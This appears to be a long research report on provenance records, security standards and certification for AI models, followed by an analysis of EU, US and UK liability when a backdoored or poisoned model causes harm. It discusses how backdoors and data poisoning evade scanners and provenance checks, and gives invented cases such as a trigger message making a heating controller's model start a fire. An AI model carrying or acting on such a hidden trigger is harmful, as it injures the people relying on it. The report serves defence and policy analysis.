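Standards and certificates for model provenance fall into four groups. Recording formats define what a provenance record contains, and development rules set out how companies should build and protect a model. A management-system certificate confirms that an outside auditor has examined how a company runs its AI work. A product assessment checks one product against a standard, but the standards and methods for AI security are still in preparation.

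### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

CycloneDX, one of the two main file formats, comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) made version 1.7 an official industry standard, and that version covers machine learning models. OWASP planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*.

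OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* shows how to describe a model. Its example for the language model Qwen-7B gives Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer, Hugging Face as the supplier and an exact commit as the version. If a repository offers several quantized copies, the record can list each file as a separate component. It can also describe the tokenizer and the chat template.

The other format, SPDX, is a Linux Foundation project. Version 3.0 introduced an AI profile, a set of entries for describing models. ISO's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* still lists that version as a draft, so the official international standard is the 2021 edition, which has no AI profile. A trial version of SPDX 3.1 with revised AI and dataset profiles came out in January 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) had not listed a final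 version by 12 October.

Following a format does not guarantee a useful record. The SPDX AI profile requires exactly one entry per model for the licence that the record's author believes applies. But its training entry, *informationAboutTraining*, is free text, so software that checks the format would accept "trained on high-quality web data".

Publishers can generate part of a record automatically with Pitloom, a tool that SPDX announced in October. It extracts information from PyTorch, safetensors and other model files. Those files don't contain most of a model's training history, so the publisher has to add it.

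In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries, published an agreed list of 50 entries that an AI bill of materials should contain. Thirteen describe the model, including its producer, hash, licence, training and the earlier models it came from. Others cover the datasets, the wider AI system and its security.

The list supplements the basic entries for all software. CISA, the American cyber security agency, and its counterparts in several other countries jointly updated those entries in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Australian agency's copy (ASD's ACSC, 2026) notes that AI systems may need more entries than other software.

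The G7 list is voluntary, and no one checks whether a publisher has followed it. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says the list could still help companies meet some of their legal obligations. A record can follow the list without giving the model file's hash, the most useful fact, because an author who does not have the file should enter the hash as "unknown".

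Some entries are also vague. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on bills of materials until July 2025, liked much of the list but called many of its groups of entries "hard to measure or even hard to define", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. For example, two companies could both report "robustness" after running different tests.

### What a buyer could verify in a completed record

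Suppose a company called Northfield publishes Heron-7B, a help desk model that it fine-tuned from Alder AI's Alder-7B. The table shows the main entries in a record based on the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list. The companies, models and values are invented.

| Entry | What the record contains | Can a buyer verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Author's signature | Northfield's signature on the record | Yes, with a key or identity obtained from Northfield |
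| Model identifier | Repository name and exact commit | Yes, on the hub |
| Hashes | One each for the weights, configuration and chat template | Yes, by recomputing them |
| Model properties | Transformer design, 7 billion weights | Yes, from the files |
| Producers | Alder AI for the original training, Northfield for the fine-tuning | Partly, if both companies signed their releases |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from version 2 of Alder-7B | Partly, by comparing the two sets of weights |
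| Training method | Two passes over help desk conversations | No |
| Training data | 40,000 private conversations, with a hash of the dataset | No, unless Northfield shares the data |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Partly, by checking that Alder-7B's licence allows it |
| Security controls | ModelScan found nothing in the files | Yes, by repeating the scan |
| Security metric | Withstood 94% of attacks in a public test | Yes, by repeating the test |
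| Known flaws | A link to Northfield's security page | Only that the page exists, not that it is complete |

The buyer can check most of the record's claims about the files, but very few of its claims about training. Comparing the weights with Alder-7B's would help check whether the model was derived from it, since fine-tuned models usually stay close to the original. But a model fine-tuned to contain a backdoor can also stay close, so the comparison would not show what Northfield trained the model to do.

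The dataset's hash is useful only if Northfield later shows the data to an auditor. A matching hash would then prove that this was the file Northfield had recorded, but not that Northfield trained the model on it or used no other data.

Northfield could strengthen the weaker entries by attaching outside evidence. CycloneDX can hold claims, attestations and supporting evidence, according to Ecma International. If a laboratory had examined the training data, Northfield could include the laboratory's signed report. The buyer would have to trust the laboratory's judgement, but would no longer depend only on the seller.

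The record should give a separate hash for the chat template. The G7 list allows a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a publisher could follow it by hashing only the weights. Someone could then replace the template, and the recorded hash would still match.

### Build provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for recording how a file was produced. OpenSSF released SLSA 1.0 in April 2023 and also publishes the OMS format for signing models.

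Under SLSA, the build service that turns source code into a finished program writes a statement that identifies the finished file by its hash and describes the process and inputs that produced it. At build level 1, the publisher only has to provide this statement. At level 2, a hosted build service has to sign it. At level 3, the service must also prevent the person who started the build from accessing the signing key, and stop one build from interfering with another.

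These rules suit converting a model to GGUF, which is a short job with few inputs. A detailed SLSA statement could supply the build information that Liu and Tsai found missing from popular GGUF repositories, but it would not remove the rounding differences between computers.

Training is harder to record. It can run for months on thousands of processors, and engineers may restart it or change the data along the way. A statement could list a hash for every dataset without revealing that one of them contained poisoned documents.

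SLSA does not require an outside auditor. A buyer's software can verify the signature on a provenance statement and reject statements from any build service the buyer has not approved. The buyer still has to decide whether a service provides the protection it claims.

### Rules for secure development

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-218A in July 2024. It adapts NIST's general advice on secure software development to generative AI models. It recommends that developers protect weights and training data from unauthorised changes, track a model's provenance, and give customers hashes or signatures to check. It also recommends that organisations acquiring a model verify where it came from and scan it before use.

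NIST wrote the document under a 2023 presidential order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the revocation did not itself withdraw the document. Companies can choose to follow its advice, and NIST does not certify those that do.

Europe has a more formal standard, EN 304 223, from the telecommunications standards body ETSI. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets out 13 principles for developers, the organisations that run AI systems and those that control the data. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as their own. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

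Several of the requirements concern downloaded models. Developers must release hashes for model components they share. An organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the justification with its users. It must also repeat evaluations of any released model it plans to use, and tell users before it updates a model.

ETSI says developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so it requires them to document where they obtained public training data and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date. If researchers find that a website was serving poisoned text in March, the developer can then check whether it collected text from that site that month.

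The stated purpose of ETSI's hash requirement is to let others verify that a component is authentic, but ETSI does not require a signature. An attacker who takes over a model's page can therefore replace both the file and its hash.

ETSI recommends independent security testers but does not require them. It refers to a separate document, TS 104 216, for assessing whether an AI system meets the standard. That assessment method was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Until an established scheme exists, buyers should ask who checked a claim of compliance and how.

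### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify a model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit its own work and correct problems. It also includes measures for recording the provenance of data and managing suppliers. An organisation can exclude a measure if it explains why the measure is unnecessary.

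Independent certification bodies check compliance with this standard, but they examine the organisation rather than its models. Suppose Northfield's rules require staff to verify the hash of every model before release. An auditor selects ten releases and finds that staff skipped the check for one of them. Northfield investigates, retrains the team and shows the auditor its new procedure. It can then receive or keep its certificate, even though the auditor has not tested the weights of any of the ten models.

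The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. Northfield may release dozens of models in that time, including some it had not started developing when the auditor visited. International rules for certification bodies forbid companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or using it in a way that suggests the product itself passed. A model card that displays "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" as if it described the model would therefore be misleading.

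CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on assessment methods by two European standards bodies, lists products and management systems separately among the things an assessor can examine. A buyer may reasonably prefer a certified supplier, because an organisation that keeps good records can investigate an incident and recall a model more easily. But the certificate is evidence about the supplier's habits, and a well-run supplier can still unknowingly publish a poisoned model.

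CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes prEN 18286, a draft European quality-management standard meant to help AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In December 2025, the standard's listed publication date was 31 January 2027. It also covers how a company works rather than whether a particular set of weights is clean.

### The European cybersecurity draft

CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a standard aimed more directly at AI products, prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Their *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the May 2026 draft. The European Commission requested the standard to support a cybersecurity requirement in the AI Act. The draft's clauses on model poisoning cover prevention, detection, response, recovery and limiting the damage, and a separate clause covers testing a system's resistance to poisoning.

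The public could comment on the draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The published draft carries a warning not to call it a European Standard. It may become one unusually quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the usual final vote on AI Act standards that receive a positive response. If the final vote is skipped, the committee would address the comments only in the next version, so the first version could contain faults that experts had already pointed out.

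The standard is mainly for organisations that sell or put into service "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and lending, so it would not apply to every model on a hub. It also excludes conventional cybersecurity, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on the draft by the German standards body DIN, so ordinary malware in a model file may fall under other standards.

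Publication would not automatically create a certificate either. The AI Act determines when an outside body must assess a system, and many companies will be able to assess their own systems.

### A proposal to connect the records

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from a model's training data to each of its answers. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so nobody can replace one without breaking the chain.

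The developer would hash every training document and combine the hashes into a single value, much as Sentry does with blocks of weights. The developer could then prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the rest. The record for the weights would refer to that value. Anyone who quantized the model would sign another record, containing a link from the new file to the original and a measure of how much rounding had changed each layer. The computer running the model would sign its answers and include a hash of the weights it was using.

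This would be most helpful to customers who use a model through an API. If the provider replaced the model with a cheaper one, the hash in the signed answers should change. A dishonest provider could keep sending the old hash, so the customer would also need hardware proof of what was running. The proposal includes a place for this proof.

Sharif suggests that unusually large rounding errors in a layer may reveal tampering during quantization. This check would not stop Egashira and colleagues' attack, because the attack relies on ordinary quantization and the rounding errors could look normal at every layer.

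The proposal is an individual draft with no standing as a standard. One author at a London company submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF says people should cite one only as "work in progress". This one was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless its author renewed it. Another IETF draft, *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), proposes a standard set of statements about a model's integrity and the origin of its training data.

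### Can anyone certify that a model is clean?

The table compares the published instruments and the European draft.

| Instrument | Kind | Status | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Recording format | Ecma standard, December 2025 | None required |
| SPDX 3.0 AI profile | Recording format | In use; ISO edition still a draft | None required |
| G7 list for AI | Contents of a record | Voluntary guidance, May 2026 | None required |
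| SLSA | Build records | Version 1.0, April 2023 | None required; buyers can verify signatures |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Development rules | Voluntary guidance, July 2024 | None required |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Development rules | European standard, December 2025 | Recommended for security testing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | International standard, December 2023 | Certification bodies audit the organisation |
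| prEN 18282 | Basis for product assessment | Draft, May 2026 | Depends on the AI Act |

None of these leads to a certificate that a particular model contains no backdoor. A signature comes closest to certifying that nobody has tampered with a model, but it can reveal only changes made after the publisher signed it. The "JFrog Certified" checkmark planned for Hugging Face is based only on a scan.

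The main obstacle to certifying models is that no test is reliable enough. Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 models with one well-known kind of backdoor, so a laboratory that relied on it would have certified those five. Nobody can calculate how many backdoors of unknown kinds the scanner would miss.

The laboratory would also need evidence that many publishers do not have or will not share. To investigate poisoning, it would have to examine the model's training data, the computers used for training, and the history of any earlier model it was built from. A publisher that fine-tuned someone else's model usually has none of this evidence for the original.

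A certificate would also have to apply to an exact file, so every fine-tuned or quantized copy would need its own. At $500 each, reviewing the 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives that appeared each day in summer 2026 would cost $90,000 to $105,000 a day.

Automation could make repeated assessment cheaper. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, a method for assessing AI systems continuously as developers update them. A company could use such a method to rerun its tests automatically on each new version, but it would still need a test that could find a backdoor.

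A laboratory could already issue a narrower certificate. It could identify a file by its hash and confirm that the file matches the developer's signed release. It could also list the scanners it used, report what the model did when loaded in isolation, and describe the triggers it looked for. For a converted model, it could also try to reproduce the conversion. The certificate should name the software and settings used, and it should expire after a fixed period because researchers will discover new attacks.

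Such a certificate would give buyers an independent check on several entries that they now take on the seller's word, but it could not prove that the model had no backdoor.

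## Who is liable for a compromised model under European Union law?

A company that builds a compromised model into a consumer product will usually have to compensate anyone the product injures, even if the company was careful and an outsider planted the backdoor. Businesses that lose money because of the model have weaker rights, and the hub that hosted it will rarely have to pay.

The main law is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It imposes strict liability, so a victim doesn't have to show that anybody was careless.

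The Directive covers products that reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. A model released in October 2026 therefore remains under the old law, but the new law covers a product containing that model if the product is launched in January 2027. The Directive's original wording would have left products launched on 9 December 2026 under neither law, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the mistake in May.

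### Who can claim, and for what?

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss or corruption of data. The Directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, or to any data used for work.

Suppose malicious code in a model ruins a freelance designer's laptop and erases its files. If she also watches films on the laptop, she can claim for it, because she does not use it exclusively for work. She can claim for the cost of recovering her family photos, unless she can restore them for free from a backup. She can't claim for her clients' files.

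These limits exclude much of the harm that compromised models are known to threaten. Most of the confirmed attacks tried to steal passwords or take control of a computer. The Directive leaves data leaks, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses to other laws. Someone whose address leaked might claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but would have to show that a company had broken that law.

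Bad advice from a chatbot usually falls outside the Directive too. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* contrasts a poor career tip from a language model with an AI fault that makes a self-driving car injure someone.

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, so a victim would be too late to claim for damage from a backdoor first triggered in the twelfth year.

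### When is a model a product?

The European Union treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or on a remote server. Free software can be a product too, if a business supplies it as part of its commercial activity.

Mere information, such as an e-book or source code, is not a product. A safetensors file is hard to classify because it contains only numbers and cannot run by itself, so a publisher could argue that it is information. The better argument is that weights are software, because they determine how the program that loads them behaves. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* reports that Germany's draft law left "software" undefined so that the term could cover future technology, which also favours a broad reading.

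A consumer who buys a finished product can avoid this question, because the manufacturer is liable for harm from any defective component it built in. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible".

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting it on a public hub does not make the activity commercial, but charging for it does, as does asking for users' personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

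A hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model is therefore probably safe from a claim under the Directive. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the model.

Large developers are harder to classify because some give models away partly to attract customers to paid cloud services. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, treats software as commercial if it is a platform through which its maker earns money from other services. The Product Liability Directive does not include that example, so it is unclear whether a court applying the directive would follow it.

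It is also unclear whether an open-weight model is open-source software. The exclusion is meant for software whose developer shares the source code and lets anyone run, change and redistribute it. Many developers publish weights but keep the training data and training code private, and some licences forbid certain uses.

### When is a model defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Union confirms that a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective. A heating controller that turns a heater to full power whenever a message contains a secret phrase would clearly be defective. A warning in the manual that AI can make mistakes would not help the manufacturer, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

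A manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability by proving that it scanned and tested the model. Those checks can still prevent harm, and they are relevant if the manufacturer claims that nobody could have found the defect.

That claim is known as the development risk defence. The manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, and its own ignorance is irrelevant. It has a serious argument if no published test can find that kind of backdoor, but a much weaker one if Microsoft's scanner would have found the trigger or a comparison with the developer's signed release would have exposed a changed file. A victim might also argue that the manufacturer knew models could contain undetectable backdoors and chose one from an unknown source anyway. No court has yet decided this question under the new Directive.

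The defence is not available everywhere. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products. A manufacturer could therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Germany, for the same undetectable backdoor.

### Developers, fine-tuners and converters

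If a company builds another company's defective model into its product, the victim can claim from both, and each can be liable for the full amount. Whichever pays can then try to recover some of the money from the other under national law.

Under European Union law, a small software company can avoid these later claims if its business customer waives them in the contract. The waiver cannot reduce what either company owes the victim.

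Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it again becomes its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. Where they don't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and must also create or increase a danger. Computer Weekly suggests that training an AI system on a company's own data could count as a substantial modification.

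Fine-tuning a model to write in a friendlier tone probably would not meet both conditions, but training it to stop refusing dangerous requests might well meet them. An ordinary conversion to GGUF should not count if the model behaves as before, though adding a malicious chat template would make it more dangerous.

A fine-tuner can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This is easier if the malicious code is in a Python file that the fine-tuner never changed. If the backdoor is in the weights, fine-tuning may have changed many of the weights that encode it, and the fine-tuner would need evidence that the backdoor was there beforehand. An unmodified copy of the original model could provide that evidence.

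If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. These roles suit physical goods better than downloads. If a Chinese developer offers a model directly to Europeans on its own page, the model may have no importer.

### How does a victim prove the case?

The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. Few consumers could examine a model's billions of weights, so European Union law makes proving a claim easier in several ways.

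A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may have to compile existing information into a new document. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. For a compromised model, the evidence could include the file hashes, scan results and record of who approved the model.

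Germany has gone further by letting courts order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A court might use this power to obtain a hub's upload records. Third parties can refuse to reveal business secrets, and a refusal does not lead the court to presume a defect.

The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned during normal use. If a heater turns itself on and starts a fire, that may well count as an obvious malfunction, and the victim would then not need to find the backdoor's trigger.

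In less obvious cases, technical complexity may make the defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove. The victim then only has to show that the defect or effect is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can present evidence against any of these presumptions.

### What if an attacker caused the harm?

A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming an attacker who exploited a defect in its product. A court can reduce the payment if the victim was careless, for example by failing to install a security update.

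The manufacturer is generally not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This would protect a developer that released a safe model which an attacker later altered on a hub. A signed manifest that lists a different hash for the file would be good evidence that the developer did not release the harmful version.

The European Union does not allow this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. If a company sends an update with a compromised model to controllers it sold a year earlier, it cannot defend itself by showing that the controllers were safe when customers bought them. It can also be liable if it fails to supply an update that a product needs to remain safe, but not if it supplied the update and the customer didn't install it.

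### When is the hub liable?

A hub that publishes its own defective model can be liable as a manufacturer. The Product Liability Directive is much more lenient towards a platform that acts only as an intermediary for other people's models.

A platform on which consumers buy from traders can be liable in the same way as a shop if it leads an average consumer to believe that the seller is the platform itself or a trader under its control, and if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of the victim's request. A page that clearly shows an independent uploader's name beside a free download is unlikely to meet these conditions. A cloud company that sells models under its own brand is at greater risk of liability, because a company that puts its name on a product can count as its manufacturer.

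Victims can also try to sue a hub under national law. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, then exempts the hub, as a hosting service, from liability for illegal content that users upload if it does not know about the content. In a claim for damages, the hub must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the problem, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access.

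The Digital Services Act prevents governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything that users upload. It also lets a platform search voluntarily and in good faith for illegal content without losing its exemption from liability for that reason alone. A hub therefore has no general duty under the Act to scan every model, but fear of liability is not a good reason to avoid scanning.

A security firm's report that names the file and explains the malicious code probably gives a hub enough knowledge to end the exemption, but an automatic "unsafe" label probably does not, since most such labels on pickle files seem to be mistaken. The Act requires hosting services to let people submit such reports electronically. A hub that received one and still offered the file two weeks later would struggle to show that it had acted quickly.

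A hub that loses the exemption is liable only if the victim proves that it broke a duty under national law, such as a duty to take reasonable care.

### An example with a backdoored model

Suppose an anonymous account uploads a backdoored language model to a hub as a free download. A German company, Kaminova, builds it into a €200 controller that lets people manage their heating by voice and reads their messages aloud. Anna buys one from an electronics shop in March 2027.

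A month later, she receives a message that contains the backdoor's trigger. The model turns an electric heater to full power, and the heater starts a fire. The table shows which of Anna's losses the Directive covers. The names and sums are invented.

| Loss | Amount | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for burns and lost wages | €4,000 | Yes |
| Repairs to the living room | €18,000 | Yes |
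| Recovery of family photos from a damaged drive | €600 | Yes |
| The controller | €200 | No, because it is the defective product |
| A laptop that Anna used only for work | €1,200 | No |

Kaminova is the manufacturer and owes Anna €22,600 of her €24,000 loss. She may also receive compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Kaminova can't avoid paying by showing that the uploader planted the backdoor, or by relying on a liability exclusion in its sales contract. Its best defence is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

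The uploader would be liable under ordinary tort law for causing the harm deliberately, and has probably committed a crime. The Product Liability Directive may not apply to the uploader, who gave the model away and may not have been acting commercially. Whether it applies makes little practical difference, because Anna does not know who the uploader is.

The hub did not make the model or sell Anna the controller, so it is not liable under the Directive. The hosting exemption would probably defeat a claim under national law. If the hub had ignored convincing evidence from a researcher before Kaminova downloaded the model, Anna could argue that the hub's carelessness contributed to the fire.

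As a distributor, the shop avoids liability under the Directive if Anna can identify Kaminova from the box, or if the shop names the company within a month of her request.

If the uploader had altered a well-known company's model, that company could argue that it never released the harmful version, and Kaminova would remain liable. Kaminova had nobody to share the cost with because it chose a model from an anonymous account. If it had bought a defective model from an established European supplier instead, Anna could also have claimed from the supplier, and Kaminova might have recovered some of what it paid.

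### How far have member states adopted the Directive?

The directive works mainly through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since completed its law and published it on 27 October. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December, although its government had said it would meet the deadline.

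If a country misses the deadline, a consumer there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The consumer might also claim compensation from the state for its delay, but this would require a second, more difficult case.

The Directive requires national laws to be nearly the same, but some differences remain. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording to define when a case is too difficult for the victim to prove in the usual way. Denmark plans to keep a separate rule under which a distributor may have to prove that it did not make the product dangerous. If other countries' courts or companies challenge these differences, European judges may have to decide whether the Directive permits them.

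### What can a business victim do?

Suppose Kaminova has to replace 5,000 controllers after the fire. It cannot recover the cost under the Directive, because it is a company. It would have to rely on national tort law or on a contract with whoever supplied the model. If it downloaded the model for free from an anonymous account, it is unlikely to have a useful contractual promise to enforce.

National tort law usually requires proof of fault, and countries differ on which losses it covers. French law can, in principle, compensate any kind of loss caused by a person's fault. Germany's main rule on negligence protects things like health and property but does not cover purely financial loss, so Kaminova's replacement costs would be difficult to recover there.

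In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier by helping victims, including businesses, to obtain evidence and prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, while reconsidering whether the EU regulated too much. Business victims therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules.

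### The duty to check components

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make software and connected devices secure before they sell them. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it applies directly in every member state. It does not give victims a right to compensation, but if a manufacturer breaks its safety rules, a court hearing a claim under the Directive can presume that the product was defective.

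From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must take due care that third-party components do not make their products insecure, according to *CHAPTER II*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles. The duty covers free and open-source components that nobody supplied commercially. Kaminova would therefore have to check a model even if the model's publisher had no duties under the Act.

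The European Union suggests four ways to check a component:

- Look for a CE mark, the label that manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules.
- Check whether the component receives regular security updates.
- Search public databases for known vulnerabilities.
- Carry out additional security tests.

The first three would reveal little about most downloaded models. A free model from a hobbyist is unlikely to have a CE mark, a backdoored model can receive regular updates, and vulnerability databases do not list most malicious models. Manufacturers would have to rely mainly on additional tests, such as scanning the files and loading them in isolation. The amount of care depends on the risk, so a model that controls heaters needs more checks than one that suggests recipes.

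A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must fix it and tell whoever makes or maintains the component. Notifying the developer works well if the vulnerability was an honest mistake, but is pointless if the developer planted it as a backdoor. In that case, the manufacturer would do better to warn the model hub too.

The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. It must provide more details within 72 hours. For a severe incident, it must also submit a final report within a month of that second notice.

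An incident can be severe if it leads to malicious code running in the product or on a customer's systems. If Kaminova found that a model had installed password-stealing software on its controllers, it would have to send the first warning by the next day. It would also have to tell affected customers about the incident and how to protect themselves.

Hubs have fewer duties because the European Union does not treat hosting software on an open repository as supplying it on the market. A hub counts as a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. An organisation that gives sustained support to important open-source software can instead be an "open-source software steward", with lighter duties than a manufacturer, including having a cybersecurity policy and cooperating with the authorities.

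Hosting can be part of a steward's work, but a steward must also play a main role in keeping the software viable. An organisation that maintains a widely used model-loading library might qualify, but a hub would not become the steward of every abandoned model it hosts.

In July 2026, the European Commission published guidance confirming that remote access alone does not bring software under the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026). A company that offers a model only through an API may therefore fall outside the Act. The Product Liability Directive can still apply, because it treats remote software as a product.

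The Act allows the Commission to create voluntary programmes for attesting the security of open-source software. Manufacturers, users or governments could pay for an assessment, even if they did not develop the software. Such a programme could fund one shared review of a popular model instead of leaving every manufacturer to check it alone.

### The AI Act's rules on poisoning

The AI Act has the EU's most specific rules on poisoned models, but they apply mainly to high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must make them resistant to attack. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to model poisoning, which the Act describes as tampering with pre-trained components used in training. The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to explain how to meet these requirements.

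A bank that builds a credit-scoring system from a downloaded model can be a provider, and it cannot pass its duties to the model's publisher by saying it did not train the original model. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, also takes on the provider's duties. Kaminova's heating controller would probably not be high-risk, so the Act's poisoning rules would not protect Anna.

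Suppliers to a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its provider the information and technical help it needs. Publishers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to companies that build on their models. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models, except the most capable ones, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk". Developers of models in that class must also protect them against cyberattacks.

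The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. An amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, a bank that ignored the risk of model poisoning would not break this part of the AI Act, though it could still break data protection or banking rules.

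## Who is liable in the United States and the United Kingdom, and what do contracts change?

Someone harmed by a compromised model in the United States or the United Kingdom would usually have to prove that a company was careless. Neither country has adopted the EU's strict liability for software, although some American courts have begun to treat apps as products and the United Kingdom is considering a similar change. No court in either country appears to have decided a case about a compromised model. The closest cases involve a malicious app, a hacked software tool and chatbots.

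### What would an American claimant have to prove?

Most American tort law is state law, so the details vary by state. In a negligence case, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. According to a report quoted by Barnold Law (2024), developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, and can be liable if they are careless in storing or testing an advanced AI system.

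If an attacker guesses the password to a well-known developer's hub account and replaces the developer's model, a victim could argue that the developer should have protected the account with two-factor authentication. If a model's publisher planted the malicious code, the victim could sue for deliberate wrongdoing, but would first have to find the publisher.

The deployer is much easier to find, and it chose the model. Lawsuits against Mercor, a company that hires contractors to help train AI models, suggest that victims will usually sue the deployer first. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting to AI models, and used it to get into Mercor's systems. By late April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over the exposure of contractors' personal data, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). SC Media's *Mercor subjected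 to several breach-related lawsuits* lists negligence and breach of an implied contract among the claims.

One of the first suits named only Mercor, not the maker of LiteLLM, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Mercor disputes the claims, and no court appears to have ruled on them. LiteLLM is not a model, but a company that lost customers' data through a malicious model would probably face the same kind of suit.

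### Could skipping a scan count as carelessness?

The US case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) would weaken a deployer's defence that few organisations scan the models they download. In March 1928, two tugs lost two coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. With working radios, the tugs would have received weather warnings, but most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

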